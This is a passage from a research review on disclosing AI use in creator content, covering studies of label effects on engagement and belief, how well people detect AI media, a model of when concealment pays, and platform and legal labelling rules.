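The most encouraging result for creators who disclose comes from real viewing data. In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) compared categories where AI videos were common with categories where they were rare, before and after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened after the policy was probably due to it.

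Plays and likes of AI videos generally fell after the policy took effect. But labeled AI videos got more engagement than unlabeled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. Li and colleagues conclude that open disclosure eases viewers' distrust.

The researchers call these findings preliminary and say they still have to address the possibility that something else determines both which videos get labels and which become popular. For example, creators who follow a new rule promptly may also plan their videos carefully and know their audience. The platform may also be quicker to check videos that are already spreading. Either would make labelled videos look more popular even if the label had no effect on their popularity or slightly reduced it.

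Their explanation could still be right for videos that look like AI. Once a platform requires labels, a viewer who sees an obviously synthetic face without one may conclude that the creator is hiding something. Akpinar's readers reacted in a somewhat similar way, trusting AI-edited summaries more when they knew where the text came from than when they had to guess. Disclosure is much more likely to help when viewers would otherwise be suspicious than when they would otherwise believe a person made everything.

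Other experiments found almost no effect. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, an "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to like a post by 0.02 standard deviations and to share it by 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large fall, but not a small one. Sherlock Comms mentions another experiment, with 911 people, in which labels helped them recognise AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share. Both results are weak evidence about a creator's own audience, because a label can't weaken a viewer's connection to the person posting if the viewer never felt one.

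### Why the results differ

The simplest way to reconcile these studies is to ask what people would have believed without the disclosure. If they would have assumed that a person made the post, as most people presumably did on TikTok, disclosure can only lower how much of it they think was human. People who already suspected AI learn little about the post from the disclosure, but they do learn that the creator was honest. Together with the likelihood that better creators started using labels sooner, this explains fairly well why the findings of Carney and colleagues differ from those of Li and colleagues.

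That explanation doesn't fit the weather report. Hardly anyone recognised the clip as AI, so by that reasoning the label should have put viewers off, yet they were keener to keep watching. Novelty is a better explanation, and if that is right, the benefit won't last. TikTok has reported labelling more than 1.3 billion videos, according to Xiao and colleagues, and viewers won't stay curious about a label they see several times an hour.

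Familiarity should reduce some of the losses too. The unpleasant surprise that Wang, Jung and Bapna describe depends on people expecting a human, and they will expect one less often as virtual influencers become more common. The inference about effort may last longer, because it depends on people believing that AI makes the work easy, and they will have more reason to believe that as the tools improve.

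The kind of content seems to change the size of the effect more than its direction. Disclosure did the most damage to sunsets and handmade goods, where people want something from a person, while the positive results involved a product video and a forecast. But the factual posts in the Copenhagen experiments also lost 27 points when they were labelled as AI-generated. Creators who make tutorials can expect disclosure to hurt them less than it hurts diarists, but they have no good reason to expect it to help.

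Some of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of engagement as the same. People can be curious enough to keep watching a video and still feel less warmly towards its creator, so a rise in watching doesn't contradict a weaker connection. But disclosure doesn't reliably make people curious enough to watch, because in the field experiment with 1.8 million people it reduced even three-second plays, which take very little curiosity. That experiment deserves more weight than stated intentions about a screenshot because it used random assignment and measured real behaviour.

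Disclosure most likely reduces engagement modestly on posts that show or come from a person. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, points out that such losses could discourage people from disclosing. Most creators would never notice a 7% fall in their own statistics, where one video may easily get five times as many likes as the next. But creators also read headlines about the losses, and one who believes that disclosure reduces views while rivals keep quiet may decide not to disclose.

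None of these studies followed the same viewers for long enough to see whether they came back, which matters more to a creator than a single like. A platform could test this by making the AI label prominent for some randomly chosen viewers and discreet for others, then counting how many in each group watched the creator's next ten videos or renewed a subscription. It couldn't hide the label from one group in the EU, where rules have required clear identification of certain AI content since 2 August 2026. Varying the label's prominence would be a weaker test than removing it, but the viewers would be people who already followed the creator.

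## Undisclosed use, suspicion and being found out

A creator who doesn't disclose AI use avoids the disclosure penalty for as long as nobody notices. How long that lasts depends on how well viewers can recognise synthetic media and how readily they suspect it, because an audience can turn against a creator on suspicion alone.

### What people can recognise

Most people are only a little better than chance at recognizing AI-generated voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, and thought a cloned voice belonged to the same person as the original about 80% of the time. AI-generated faces may be harder to detect. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, describe earlier research in which AI-generated faces seemed more human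 to people than photographs of real ones, a point that cloned voices had not reached.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real video clips and 18 AI-generated ones. The viewers judged 60% of the clips correctly. They caught 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI. The clips showed historical footage, film scenes and nature, so we can't tell from the results how well fans would spot an AI copy of someone they have watched for years.

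*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had three reviewers judge each of 17,850 videos and let them say they were uncertain. Their judgements were correct 60.3% of the time for generated videos and 71.9% of the time for real ones.

People do no better with text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52% of the time, and another study where training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But the paper also cites research in which people who write with language models every day identified AI-written articles very accurately.

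That exception matters to creators. If 100,000 people watch a video, a single viewer who notices the problem and comments on it can prompt the rest to look again, as Janie's viewers did with her dresser. The average viewer's accuracy therefore understates the risk of exposure. But *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who are overconfident about spotting AI video also tend to intend to share videos, so some undisclosed AI may spread through people who are sure they would have noticed it.

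### Ratings without a label

When people don't know that AI was involved, they generally rate its work about as highly as human work. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested whether AI-altered posts would seem more trustworthy because they were more clearly written. They didn't, and participants could barely tell which posts AI had altered. When in doubt, they assumed that a human had written the post, which helps people who conceal their use of AI.

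Advertising provides much larger tests, with real customers. *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used data from Taboola, which places ads on sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating images. The researchers compared 4,633 "sibling" ads from 202 advertisers. Sibling ads were launched by the same advertiser on the same day in the same campaign, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Viewers were not told which images came from AI. The study is a quasi-experiment because the advertisers, not the researchers, chose the images.

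On average, the two kinds of image did about equally well. The researchers then asked people to rate how much each image looked like AI, and they rated about a quarter of the human-made images as likely or definitely AI-generated. The table shows the share of views that led to a click.

| Image | Didn't look like AI | Looked like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

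These are raw averages, and the products and campaigns behind them differ. In a draft from January 2025, Exner and colleagues compared sibling ads while controlling for wording, colours and other visual features. AI images that looked definitely human-made drew about a third more clicks than human-made images that looked equally human, but this advantage disappeared as the AI images looked more artificial. Among human-made images, looking like AI made no statistically reliable difference to clicks. The 0.55% in the table is therefore weak evidence that viewers penalised human-made images for looking like AI.

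Nobody randomly assigned how artificial an image looked, so people may have avoided some images because they were ugly. The raters correctly associated strong colours with AI, but they wrongly took large faces as a sign of human work, when the AI tool tended to produce larger faces. The tool used an image generator that is now very old. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports a smaller test with models from 2024 and 2025, whose pictures were more convincing but still sometimes looked like AI to people.

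More recent advertising results favour AI more clearly. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a carefully designed AI system whose visuals beat those of human designers. In a field study covered by The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, ads that AI created from scratch had a click rate 19% higher than the human-made version, and did much better than human designs that AI had edited. But someone who clicks on an ad for a laptop has no relationship with whoever made the picture, so these studies don't show how a creator's regular viewers would respond.

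### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Audiences also suspect AI use when nobody has disclosed or exposed any. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, from September 2026, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged reviews that accused the book of being AI-written, and a person checked each flagged review. The paper found 38 such reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI but below 6% in each of the other seven categories.

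Some reviewers had good evidence. In the gardening category, which had the second-highest rate at 5.7%, they complained of an author who didn't seem to exist and a colouring book with strange figures. Others pointed to dashes, repetitive sentences or a lack of substance, and seven of the 36 accusations that could be classified came with no evidence. One long-time reader of a well-known gardening writer said that her new book "doesn't read like her at all", a complaint that a creator's fans are best placed to make. The study doesn't establish whether this reader or most of the others were right.

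Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some readers now seem to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. The book's subject also influences them. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% if it was about a non-technical subject. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text, but a human who makes videos about chatbots should probably still expect more suspicion than one who covers a non-technical subject.

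The accusations had no visible effect on sales. The accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the other books, and the difference was not statistically significant. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews called it AI-written. However, the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

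### The Replicant Effect

The Replicant Effect, named after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, is the distrust that arises when human and AI work are mixed. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) discovered it by asking people to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on short profiles.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the hosts had written all the profiles and others that AI had written them all. Average trust was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups. In the second, they told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly people suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host.

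A third experiment used new profiles, half of which had sounded like AI to an earlier group. People who believed that every host had written their own profile rated the AI-sounding ones 71.1 on average. People who thought they were reading a mixture and had to guess the source of each profile rated them 66.2. Labelling the supposed AI profiles didn't remove the effect, so people weren't reacting only to uncertainty about the source. Jakesch and colleagues think a mixture draws attention to where the text came from. Some participants resented the hosts for using AI, and one wondered "what else they'll be lazy about".

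The hosts had written every profile themselves, so the experiments measured what happens to honest people whose writing sounds like AI. Their loss of five points was small but undeserved.

Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested whether the effect also occurs in video. They showed 2,000 people short clips of speakers telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and in others an animated avatar replaced the speaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the speaker was 0.51 among people who saw only unaltered clips and 0.485 among those who saw only avatars. Among people who saw a mixture, trust was 0.499 for unaltered clips and 0.419 for avatars, a gap about three times as large. Smoothed skin and a virtual background also lowered trust slightly among people who saw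 a mixture, but not among those who saw only clips altered in this way.

Participants were no more likely to think that the avatars were lying, and were no worse at telling truth from lies, though they were hardly better than chance to begin with. Viewers could therefore trust a creator who appears as an avatar less as a person but still believe what the creator says. But the avatars were obviously artificial, and seeing them right after real faces may have made them look worse. Listeners wouldn't compare a hidden voice clone with a real voice in this way until somebody pointed out the clone.

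### False accusations and proof of human work

Creators who work without AI have no reliable way to avoid looking as if they use it, because people disagree about the signs. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that people often treat wordiness and grammatical errors as evidence of AI, although neither is a good guide. Experienced users of language models tend to look for flawless grammar instead, so a writer can attract suspicion with or without mistakes. One Amazon reviewer couldn't decide whether a book was AI slop, badly edited, or written by someone whose first language wasn't English, which suggests that such guesses might harm people who write in a second language.

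Answering an accusation of AI use can take days, even if the accusation took only a minute to write. Creators whose sponsors forbid AI could lose a deal in the meantime, and those who never appear on camera have less evidence that their work is their own. Some will start avoiding dashes or favourite phrases to look more human, and lose part of their personal voice as a result.

Detection software doesn't settle these disputes. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite research in which leading detectors were often less than 80% accurate. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 80% of AI-written scripts and 80% of human-written ones, and 10 scripts in every 100 are AI-written. It will flag 8 of the AI-written scripts and 18 of the 90 human-written ones, so people will have written most of the scripts it flags. Passing a detector is also weak evidence that a person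 wrote the script. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a test on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of text from ordinary prompts but only 3% of text from a model trained further on an author's own books. An established creator has plenty of past scripts to train such a model on.

Creators can publish evidence of how they work, but each kind supports only a narrow claim. Uncut footage makes it much more believable that a person spoke the words but doesn't show who wrote them. A document's editing history shows the text being typed line by line, but the typist could have been copying a chatbot's reply. A camera that digitally signs its files can show that nobody has altered a recording since it was made, but the camera could have been filming a screen. Answering viewers' questions live is good evidence that a creator understands the subject, but not that they wrote an earlier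 script.

No record can show that someone never consulted AI on another device. A specific claim, such as "I filmed this in my kitchen", is easier to support than the claim that no AI was involved. Established creators have an advantage because their videos from before 2022 show how they talked before ChatGPT. However, Hank Green's archive didn't end the suspicion of him, and newcomers don't have an archive.

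### When hiding AI use pays

Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between disclosing and hiding AI use. In a simplified version, a piece of content is worth *v* to its creator if the audience thinks a human made it. If the creator discloses the AI use, the content keeps a fraction *f* of that value. If the creator hides it and the platform detects it, the audience also punishes the concealment, leaving only a fraction *k* of the disclosed value, or *kfv*.

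If *v* = 100, *f* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, disclosure yields 80 and detected concealment yields 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. If the probability of detection is *p*, concealment yields an average of 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 100 − 60*p*. This is more than 80 only if *p* is below one third.

More generally, hiding AI use is worthwhile if *p* is less than (1 − *f*)/(1 − *kf*). The value of the content cancels out, so in this version hiding is no more worthwhile for a hit video than for a flop. The threshold depends instead on the audience's attitude. If disclosure reduces the content's value by only 7%, about the drop in likes on TikTok, and *k* stays at 0.5, hiding is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below about 13%. But if disclosure reduces the value by 20% and the audience barely minds concealment, with *k* at 0.9, hiding is worthwhile up to a 71% chance of detection. An audience that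 wants honesty can encourage it by being kinder to creators who disclose as well as by being harsher to those who don't. Nobody seems to have measured *k* for a creator's income, though Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust falls more after exposure than after disclosure suggests that *k* is below 1.

In the full model, creators also decide whether to use AI. AI content is cheaper to produce and can be worse or better than human content. The platform takes a share of revenue and can penalise hidden AI use, for example by removing the video or its advertising. In the simplified example, a penalty worth 20 would lower the break-even chance of detection from a third to a quarter. Wu and colleagues assume that detection is right more than half the time, so the creator in the example would always disclose.

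Other creators would not, because *f* varies with the audience and the type of content. When AI is moderately good, creators whose audiences dislike it most avoid it, those whose audiences hardly mind disclose it, and those in between hide it. Audiences of creators who hide AI therefore mind it more than audiences of creators who disclose it. This resembles the gap that Fang and colleagues found between writers and readers.

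Wu and colleagues recommend that a platform require disclosure only when both the quality of AI content and the money it saves are moderate, and otherwise rely on its own detection. If AI content is poor, a disclosure rule mainly discourages creators from using AI, with little benefit to viewers' engagement. If it is very good, the rule makes viewers undervalue good work. Where disclosure is compulsory, the penalty should start high enough to deter creators from hiding their AI use, then fall as AI improves, reaching zero once it is good enough. The rule always makes AI use more transparent and reduces creators' total profit. It improves the average quality of content only while AI's work is worse than people's.

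"Best" here means most profitable for the platform. Once AI content is valuable, better detection can reduce a platform's profit under a disclosure rule, because it reveals the origin of videos that people were enjoying. A platform may therefore have a reason not to look for AI content, even when its viewers want to know about it. The model also assigns full value to an undetected AI video. This assumes that deceived viewers lose nothing, which contradicts the presence argument.

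Two other simplifications in the model matter to a working creator. First, each creator publishes only once, whereas someone who posts weekly with a 5% chance of detection each time has about a 93% chance of being caught at least once in a year, if the chances are independent. Second, the model leaves out damage to a creator's other work. Being caught is bearable if it damages one video, but not if it makes fans doubt the whole channel.

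Wu and colleagues also assume that human creators who are wrongly flagged can clear themselves without losing anything. Suppose instead that a quarter of viewers wrongly believe an honest creator secretly used AI, and value her video at 40. Its average value is then 85, only slightly more than the 80 she would get from AI work that she disclosed. AI would also save her time, so enough false suspicion could make doing the work herself the worse choice.

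### What creators owe their audience

Some creators would gain by hiding their use of AI, even allowing for the risk of being found out, but hiding it may still wrong the audience. Viewers give a creator their time, and sometimes their money, partly because they believe a particular person is talking to them. A creator who knows this and hides AI use that would change their minds is making a choice that belongs to the viewers. Like the woman who received the assistant's letters, they have grounds for complaint even if they never find out.

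Creators can reply that they don't owe viewers every production detail. Viewers don't expect a list of lenses or a note that the creator's brother suggested the opening joke. Some details are also private. A creator who uses a voice clone during an illness, for example, may not want to discuss her health. Audiences can also be unfair. Readers in Raj and colleagues' experiment gave prize-winning human stories lower ratings because the stories were falsely credited to AI. A creator might reasonably want people to judge the work before they hear how it was made.

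The reply works for lenses and for many uses of AI in research and editing. The point about unfairness is weaker, because people can spend their time and money for poor reasons. Someone who only wants handmade bowls doesn't have to justify it to the potter. The potter must not put a factory bowl on the shelf marked "handmade", but doesn't have to volunteer everything a customer might care about.

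Creators make an implicit promise to viewers when they speak as themselves in a video diary, sell a personal message or campaign against AI. If AI replaces what they promised, they owe it to viewers to say so, even if nobody asks. A plumber who used AI to tidy the script of a sink tutorial has promised nothing about the wording and doesn't need to mention it unless a viewer asks. Denying it then would be a lie. A creator who is ill can say that some of the narration is synthetic without saying why.

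Hiding AI use can also hurt other creators. Each time a creator is caught, viewers have another reason to suspect people who did the work themselves, just as the Airbnb hosts lost trust over profiles they had written. But a creator who hides AI use for years without being caught causes little of this harm, so it can't be the only reason to object to hiding AI use.

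## What AI labels must say and what viewers take from them

Platforms and some governments now require AI labels, standard marks showing that AI was used, on certain kinds of post. The rules don't cover several uses of AI that audiences care about, and viewers often infer more from a label than it states.

### Labels about process and labels about effect

A label can describe how someone made a post ("AI-generated") or warn about what the post might lead people to believe ("this image could mislead people"). *Labeling AI-generated media online* calls the first kind process-based and the second harm-based.

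The two kinds of label apply to different posts. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) explains that the clip didn't break the company's rule on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. A process label about AI would not have applied to this video, although it was plainly misleading. An AI-generated cartoon dragon would qualify for a process label even though it misleads nobody.

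Platforms tend to mix the two approaches. They decide which posts need a label largely based on whether the content could pass for real, but the label mentions only AI. Viewers don't see the reason for the label, so they have to guess whether the platform is informing or warning them.

### Platform rules

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or generates a realistic scene that never occurred. Creators must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video. Beauty filters, captions, idea generation and AI-written scripts are exempt.

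YouTube also exempts creators who clone their own voice for voiceovers or dubs. A creator could apparently have AI write a video diary, narrate it in their cloned voice over real footage of their kitchen, and publish it without a label. The rule protects viewers from false footage much better than from narration the creator neither wrote nor spoke.

Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content may have videos removed or lose their place in YouTube's Partner Program. In May 2026, YouTube also began adding labels automatically when its software detects significant photorealistic AI, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). At the same time, it moved the labels for realistic AI content to directly below longer videos and on top of Shorts. Creators can usually reverse a mistaken label, but not if YouTube's own tools made the content or if C2PA metadata, an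 industry-standard signed record of a file's origin, shows that AI generated all of it. YouTube says a label alone doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, but viewers may still respond less warmly.

TikTok's (2024) guidelines require a label on AI-generated or edited media showing realistic scenes or people, though creators may use their own caption, watermark or sticker instead. Cartoon-style AI is exempt (Fortune, 2024). Rodrigue (2026) says in *TikTok AI disclosure policy* that the rule covers realistic images and audio as well as video. TikTok issued new guidelines in September 2026, which still include a labelling clause, according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* gives advertisers a similar duty to add a label or clear disclaimer to AI-generated or significantly edited media.

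As of April 2026, Meta's rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads covers photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not images. Meta gives the example of a reel with a realistic AI voiceover and makes no exception for the creator's own voice. The Spanish cook could therefore post her English dub on YouTube without disclosing it, but might have to label the same clip on Instagram.

Smaller platforms may have no specific rule. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly said how they handled AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their ordinary rules.

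### Laws in China, the EU and New York

China's law is the broadest of the three. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, whether realistic or not. Gao and colleagues reviewed regulation and found no other country with such strict nationwide rules. AI services must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check. If a platform finds traces of AI but neither metadata nor a declaration, it must mark the post as suspected AI content.

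Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI generators must mark their output as AI-made in a machine-readable format. People who use a generator professionally must disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The disclosure duty is the one that matters to most creators. The delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 covered only the marking duty, and only for generators already on the market.

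The Act has a lighter requirement for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, where the disclosure mustn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most creators who publish an AI-drafted article under their own name could probably use that exception. Kuipers (2025) points out in the master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* that the Act doesn't directly require platforms to label AI content.

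New York's law, in force since 9 June 2026, applies only to advertising. Anyone who produces an advertisement and knows it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. A brand must disclose an invented influencer in its advertisement, but this law doesn't require it to disclose an AI replica of Khaby Lame. Whether it may use his likeness is a separate legal question.

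The table shows how the main rules apply to five uses of AI. The entries for the laws are based on a plain reading of their text, which courts may interpret differently.

| Must the creator disclose it? | YouTube | TikTok | Meta | China | EU | New York (adverts only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, or an AI script read by a person | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dub in the creator's own cloned voice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
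| Realistic generated video of the creator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic video of a virtual influencer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| AI-generated cartoon | No | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No |

The first row matters most to creators who appear on camera. None of these rules covers the uses that upset Hank Green's fans, because they all regulate what viewers see and hear. Rules that also covered research would be hard to enforce, since a platform can examine a video file but not the ChatGPT conversation that preceded it.

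### How often labels appear

Labeling rules do little to inform viewers if creators and platforms ignore them. In early 2025 Kuipers collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags. On TikTok, creators had added most of the labels themselves, and many videos that needed a label under TikTok's guidelines had none. YouTube Shorts had more labels, but they were often on videos that didn't meet YouTube's criteria, and most were in the expanded description, where few viewers look.

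These creators had used hashtags such as #aiart, so most of those who left out the label were probably careless or unaware of the rule rather than trying to hide their AI use. The sample provides little evidence about creators who do hide it. The finding about visibility is also out of date for realistic videos, because YouTube has since moved those labels.

*Unspectacular Feed* describes a more direct test by Rijsbosch and co-authors, who uploaded files carrying standard AI signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label. The platforms also commonly stripped the signals from the files, which makes it harder for the next platform to recognise a copy as AI-generated. Platforms labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified on high-risk subjects. This figure is lower partly because those videos came from real users, who had no reason to keep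 the signals intact. A screenshot of an image, for example, does not carry over its metadata.

Detection software can fill some of the gaps, but it is less reliable for partial edits. The detector used in *Unspectacular Feed* caught 73 of 100 fully generated images but only 35 of 100 AI-edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 9 of 200 real images. Platforms may have better detectors, but those also struggle when AI has changed only a small part of an image.

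TikTok has nevertheless labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to 黃 (2026), in *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*, a Taiwanese news report. During 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted over a trillion views of its "AI info" label on Instagram and over 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 views. Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared on a screen, so we don't know how many people read it. But almost nobody will see what a creator or platform puts behind a click, including the information about AI edits that Meta keeps in a menu.

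### Belief in pictures and belief in arguments

*Labeling AI-generated media online* provides the clearest evidence that labels affect belief. In two experiments in late 2023, Wittenberg and co-authors showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some of the posts had labels. After an unrelated task, people said how much they believed the claim the image implied.

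Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The larger effect would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that both mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Adding the warning lowered belief further, but the two messages together didn't do more than their separate effects would predict.

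People treated the "AI-Generated" label as a reason for doubt, even though it doesn't indicate whether an image is accurate. That was sensible in these experiments because every image was misleading. The experiments therefore can't show whether the label would also make viewers too doubtful of an accurate AI illustration.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying "False".

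Altay and Gilardi then told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label caused no scepticism among those told that AI had only improved the wording or written a first draft of the article. It did cause scepticism among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and among those given no explanation, who had apparently assumed full automation. The first experiment took place in 2023, when few people had seen such labels, and readers in 2026 may assume less AI involvement. Creators who use AI lightly still have reason to dislike a label that doesn't say how it was used.

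Labels seem to matter much less for arguments than for pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing. On average, the message moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

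The AI label made no detectable difference to this change, or to how accurate people thought the message was. The estimated difference from no label was 0.11 points, and the margin of error makes a loss of more than about 2 points unlikely. Nearly 95% of those given the AI label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. But the label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people held strong views. They also collected the data in 2024. A plain "AI-generated" label on a heated subject today might have a larger effect.

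The two results are compatible because a picture and an argument support a claim in different ways. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, so it stops being evidence once viewers learn that AI generated it. A good argument for paying student-athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. On this reasoning, a label should have little effect on how persuasive a science explainer is, but should make a travel video much less persuasive. It should most weaken a recommendation such as "this cream cleared my skin", because an AI-generated speaker can't have used the cream. Researchers could test this by putting the same label on all three.

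A tutorial fits the same pattern. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people an AI-generated video about the Pomodoro method, a way of working in timed intervals. For half of them, a label reading "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" stayed in the corner throughout. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on willingness to use the method or share the video. Viewers can try the method, so they don't need to know that anyone filmed the lesson. People who found the video more authentic did trust it more, so the label might still have reduced trust slightly by making the video seem less authentic. But Fu and colleagues measured both authenticity and trust after the video, so they can't tell which opinion came first.

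Research on news is mixed too. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI. Only ten of the studies examined disclosure, and most of those found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. Scepticism was more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight.

All of this concerns whether viewers believe a post's claims. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less for using AI even when it had only been used for proofreading, so explaining that AI did very little may do more to preserve belief in the claims than trust in the creator.

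### How much a label should say

There is only weak evidence that a longer label helps when viewers assume the worst about a short one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read an invented outlet's news articles, which carried no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a full paragraph. One of the one-line disclosures read, "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The paragraph described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

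Only the paragraph-long label lowered trust scores and the share of readers who chose to subscribe, which is surprising because it included the reassurance about human oversight that the short version lacked. It may have made readers think about AI for longer, or wonder why the outlet was explaining itself in such detail, as Schilke and Reimann suggest people do. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version. Many of the others wanted a single line with details available on request, but Instagram's figures suggest that few people would request them.

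With 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line disclosure. Readers also checked sources more often after either disclosure, and most often after the paragraph-long one. A newspaper may see this extra checking as a loss of trust, but anyone who wants readers to be careful should welcome it.

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that more detailed labels didn't change how believable AI-generated images seemed or how willing people were to like or share them. The 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, saw images with one of three labels. The shortest said only that the image was AI-generated, the next named the AI model and described the picture, and the longest added that the image might not represent real events. Participants found the longest label the clearest.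 The study didn't test AI images without a label.

Vague AI labels may put viewers off. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. People were more inclined to avoid a video labeled as only suspected of being AI than one with a clear label or no label. The researchers think viewers feel torn between what they see and what the label suggests, and scroll past to escape the discomfort.

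This matters in China, where the law requires platforms to label suspected AI content. If a detector wrongly flags a video, its creator could lose more viewers than someone who openly used AI. A platform could reduce the harm by asking creators whether they used AI before it publishes the label, though dishonest creators would deny it.

Labels could also show where AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed*, from November 2026, tested a system in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed, name the technique and explain its purpose. Viewers can open this record and blur the marked parts. Fifteen creators each posted three war-related images, and 15 viewers assessed nine posts.

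The creators disagreed about what they were disclosing. On the same fully generated picture of an airstrike, six marked nearly the whole image, three marked part of it and six marked nothing. Nine described the technique as simulating a scene, but others called it an extension or an enhancement, and one chose "audio cleanup" even though the picture had no sound. If creators who know the facts can't agree on a description, viewers will struggle to compare one creator's credits with another's. The creators took a median of 17 minutes to complete the three posts.

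Most of the viewers found the credits useful, and 14 of the 15 said the information helped them decide how far to trust an image. But in 26 of 135 assessments, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure and still gave the image a low score for authenticity. One viewer wrote of AI-generated images, "I inherently trust it less, even if it's proactively disclosed by the publisher."

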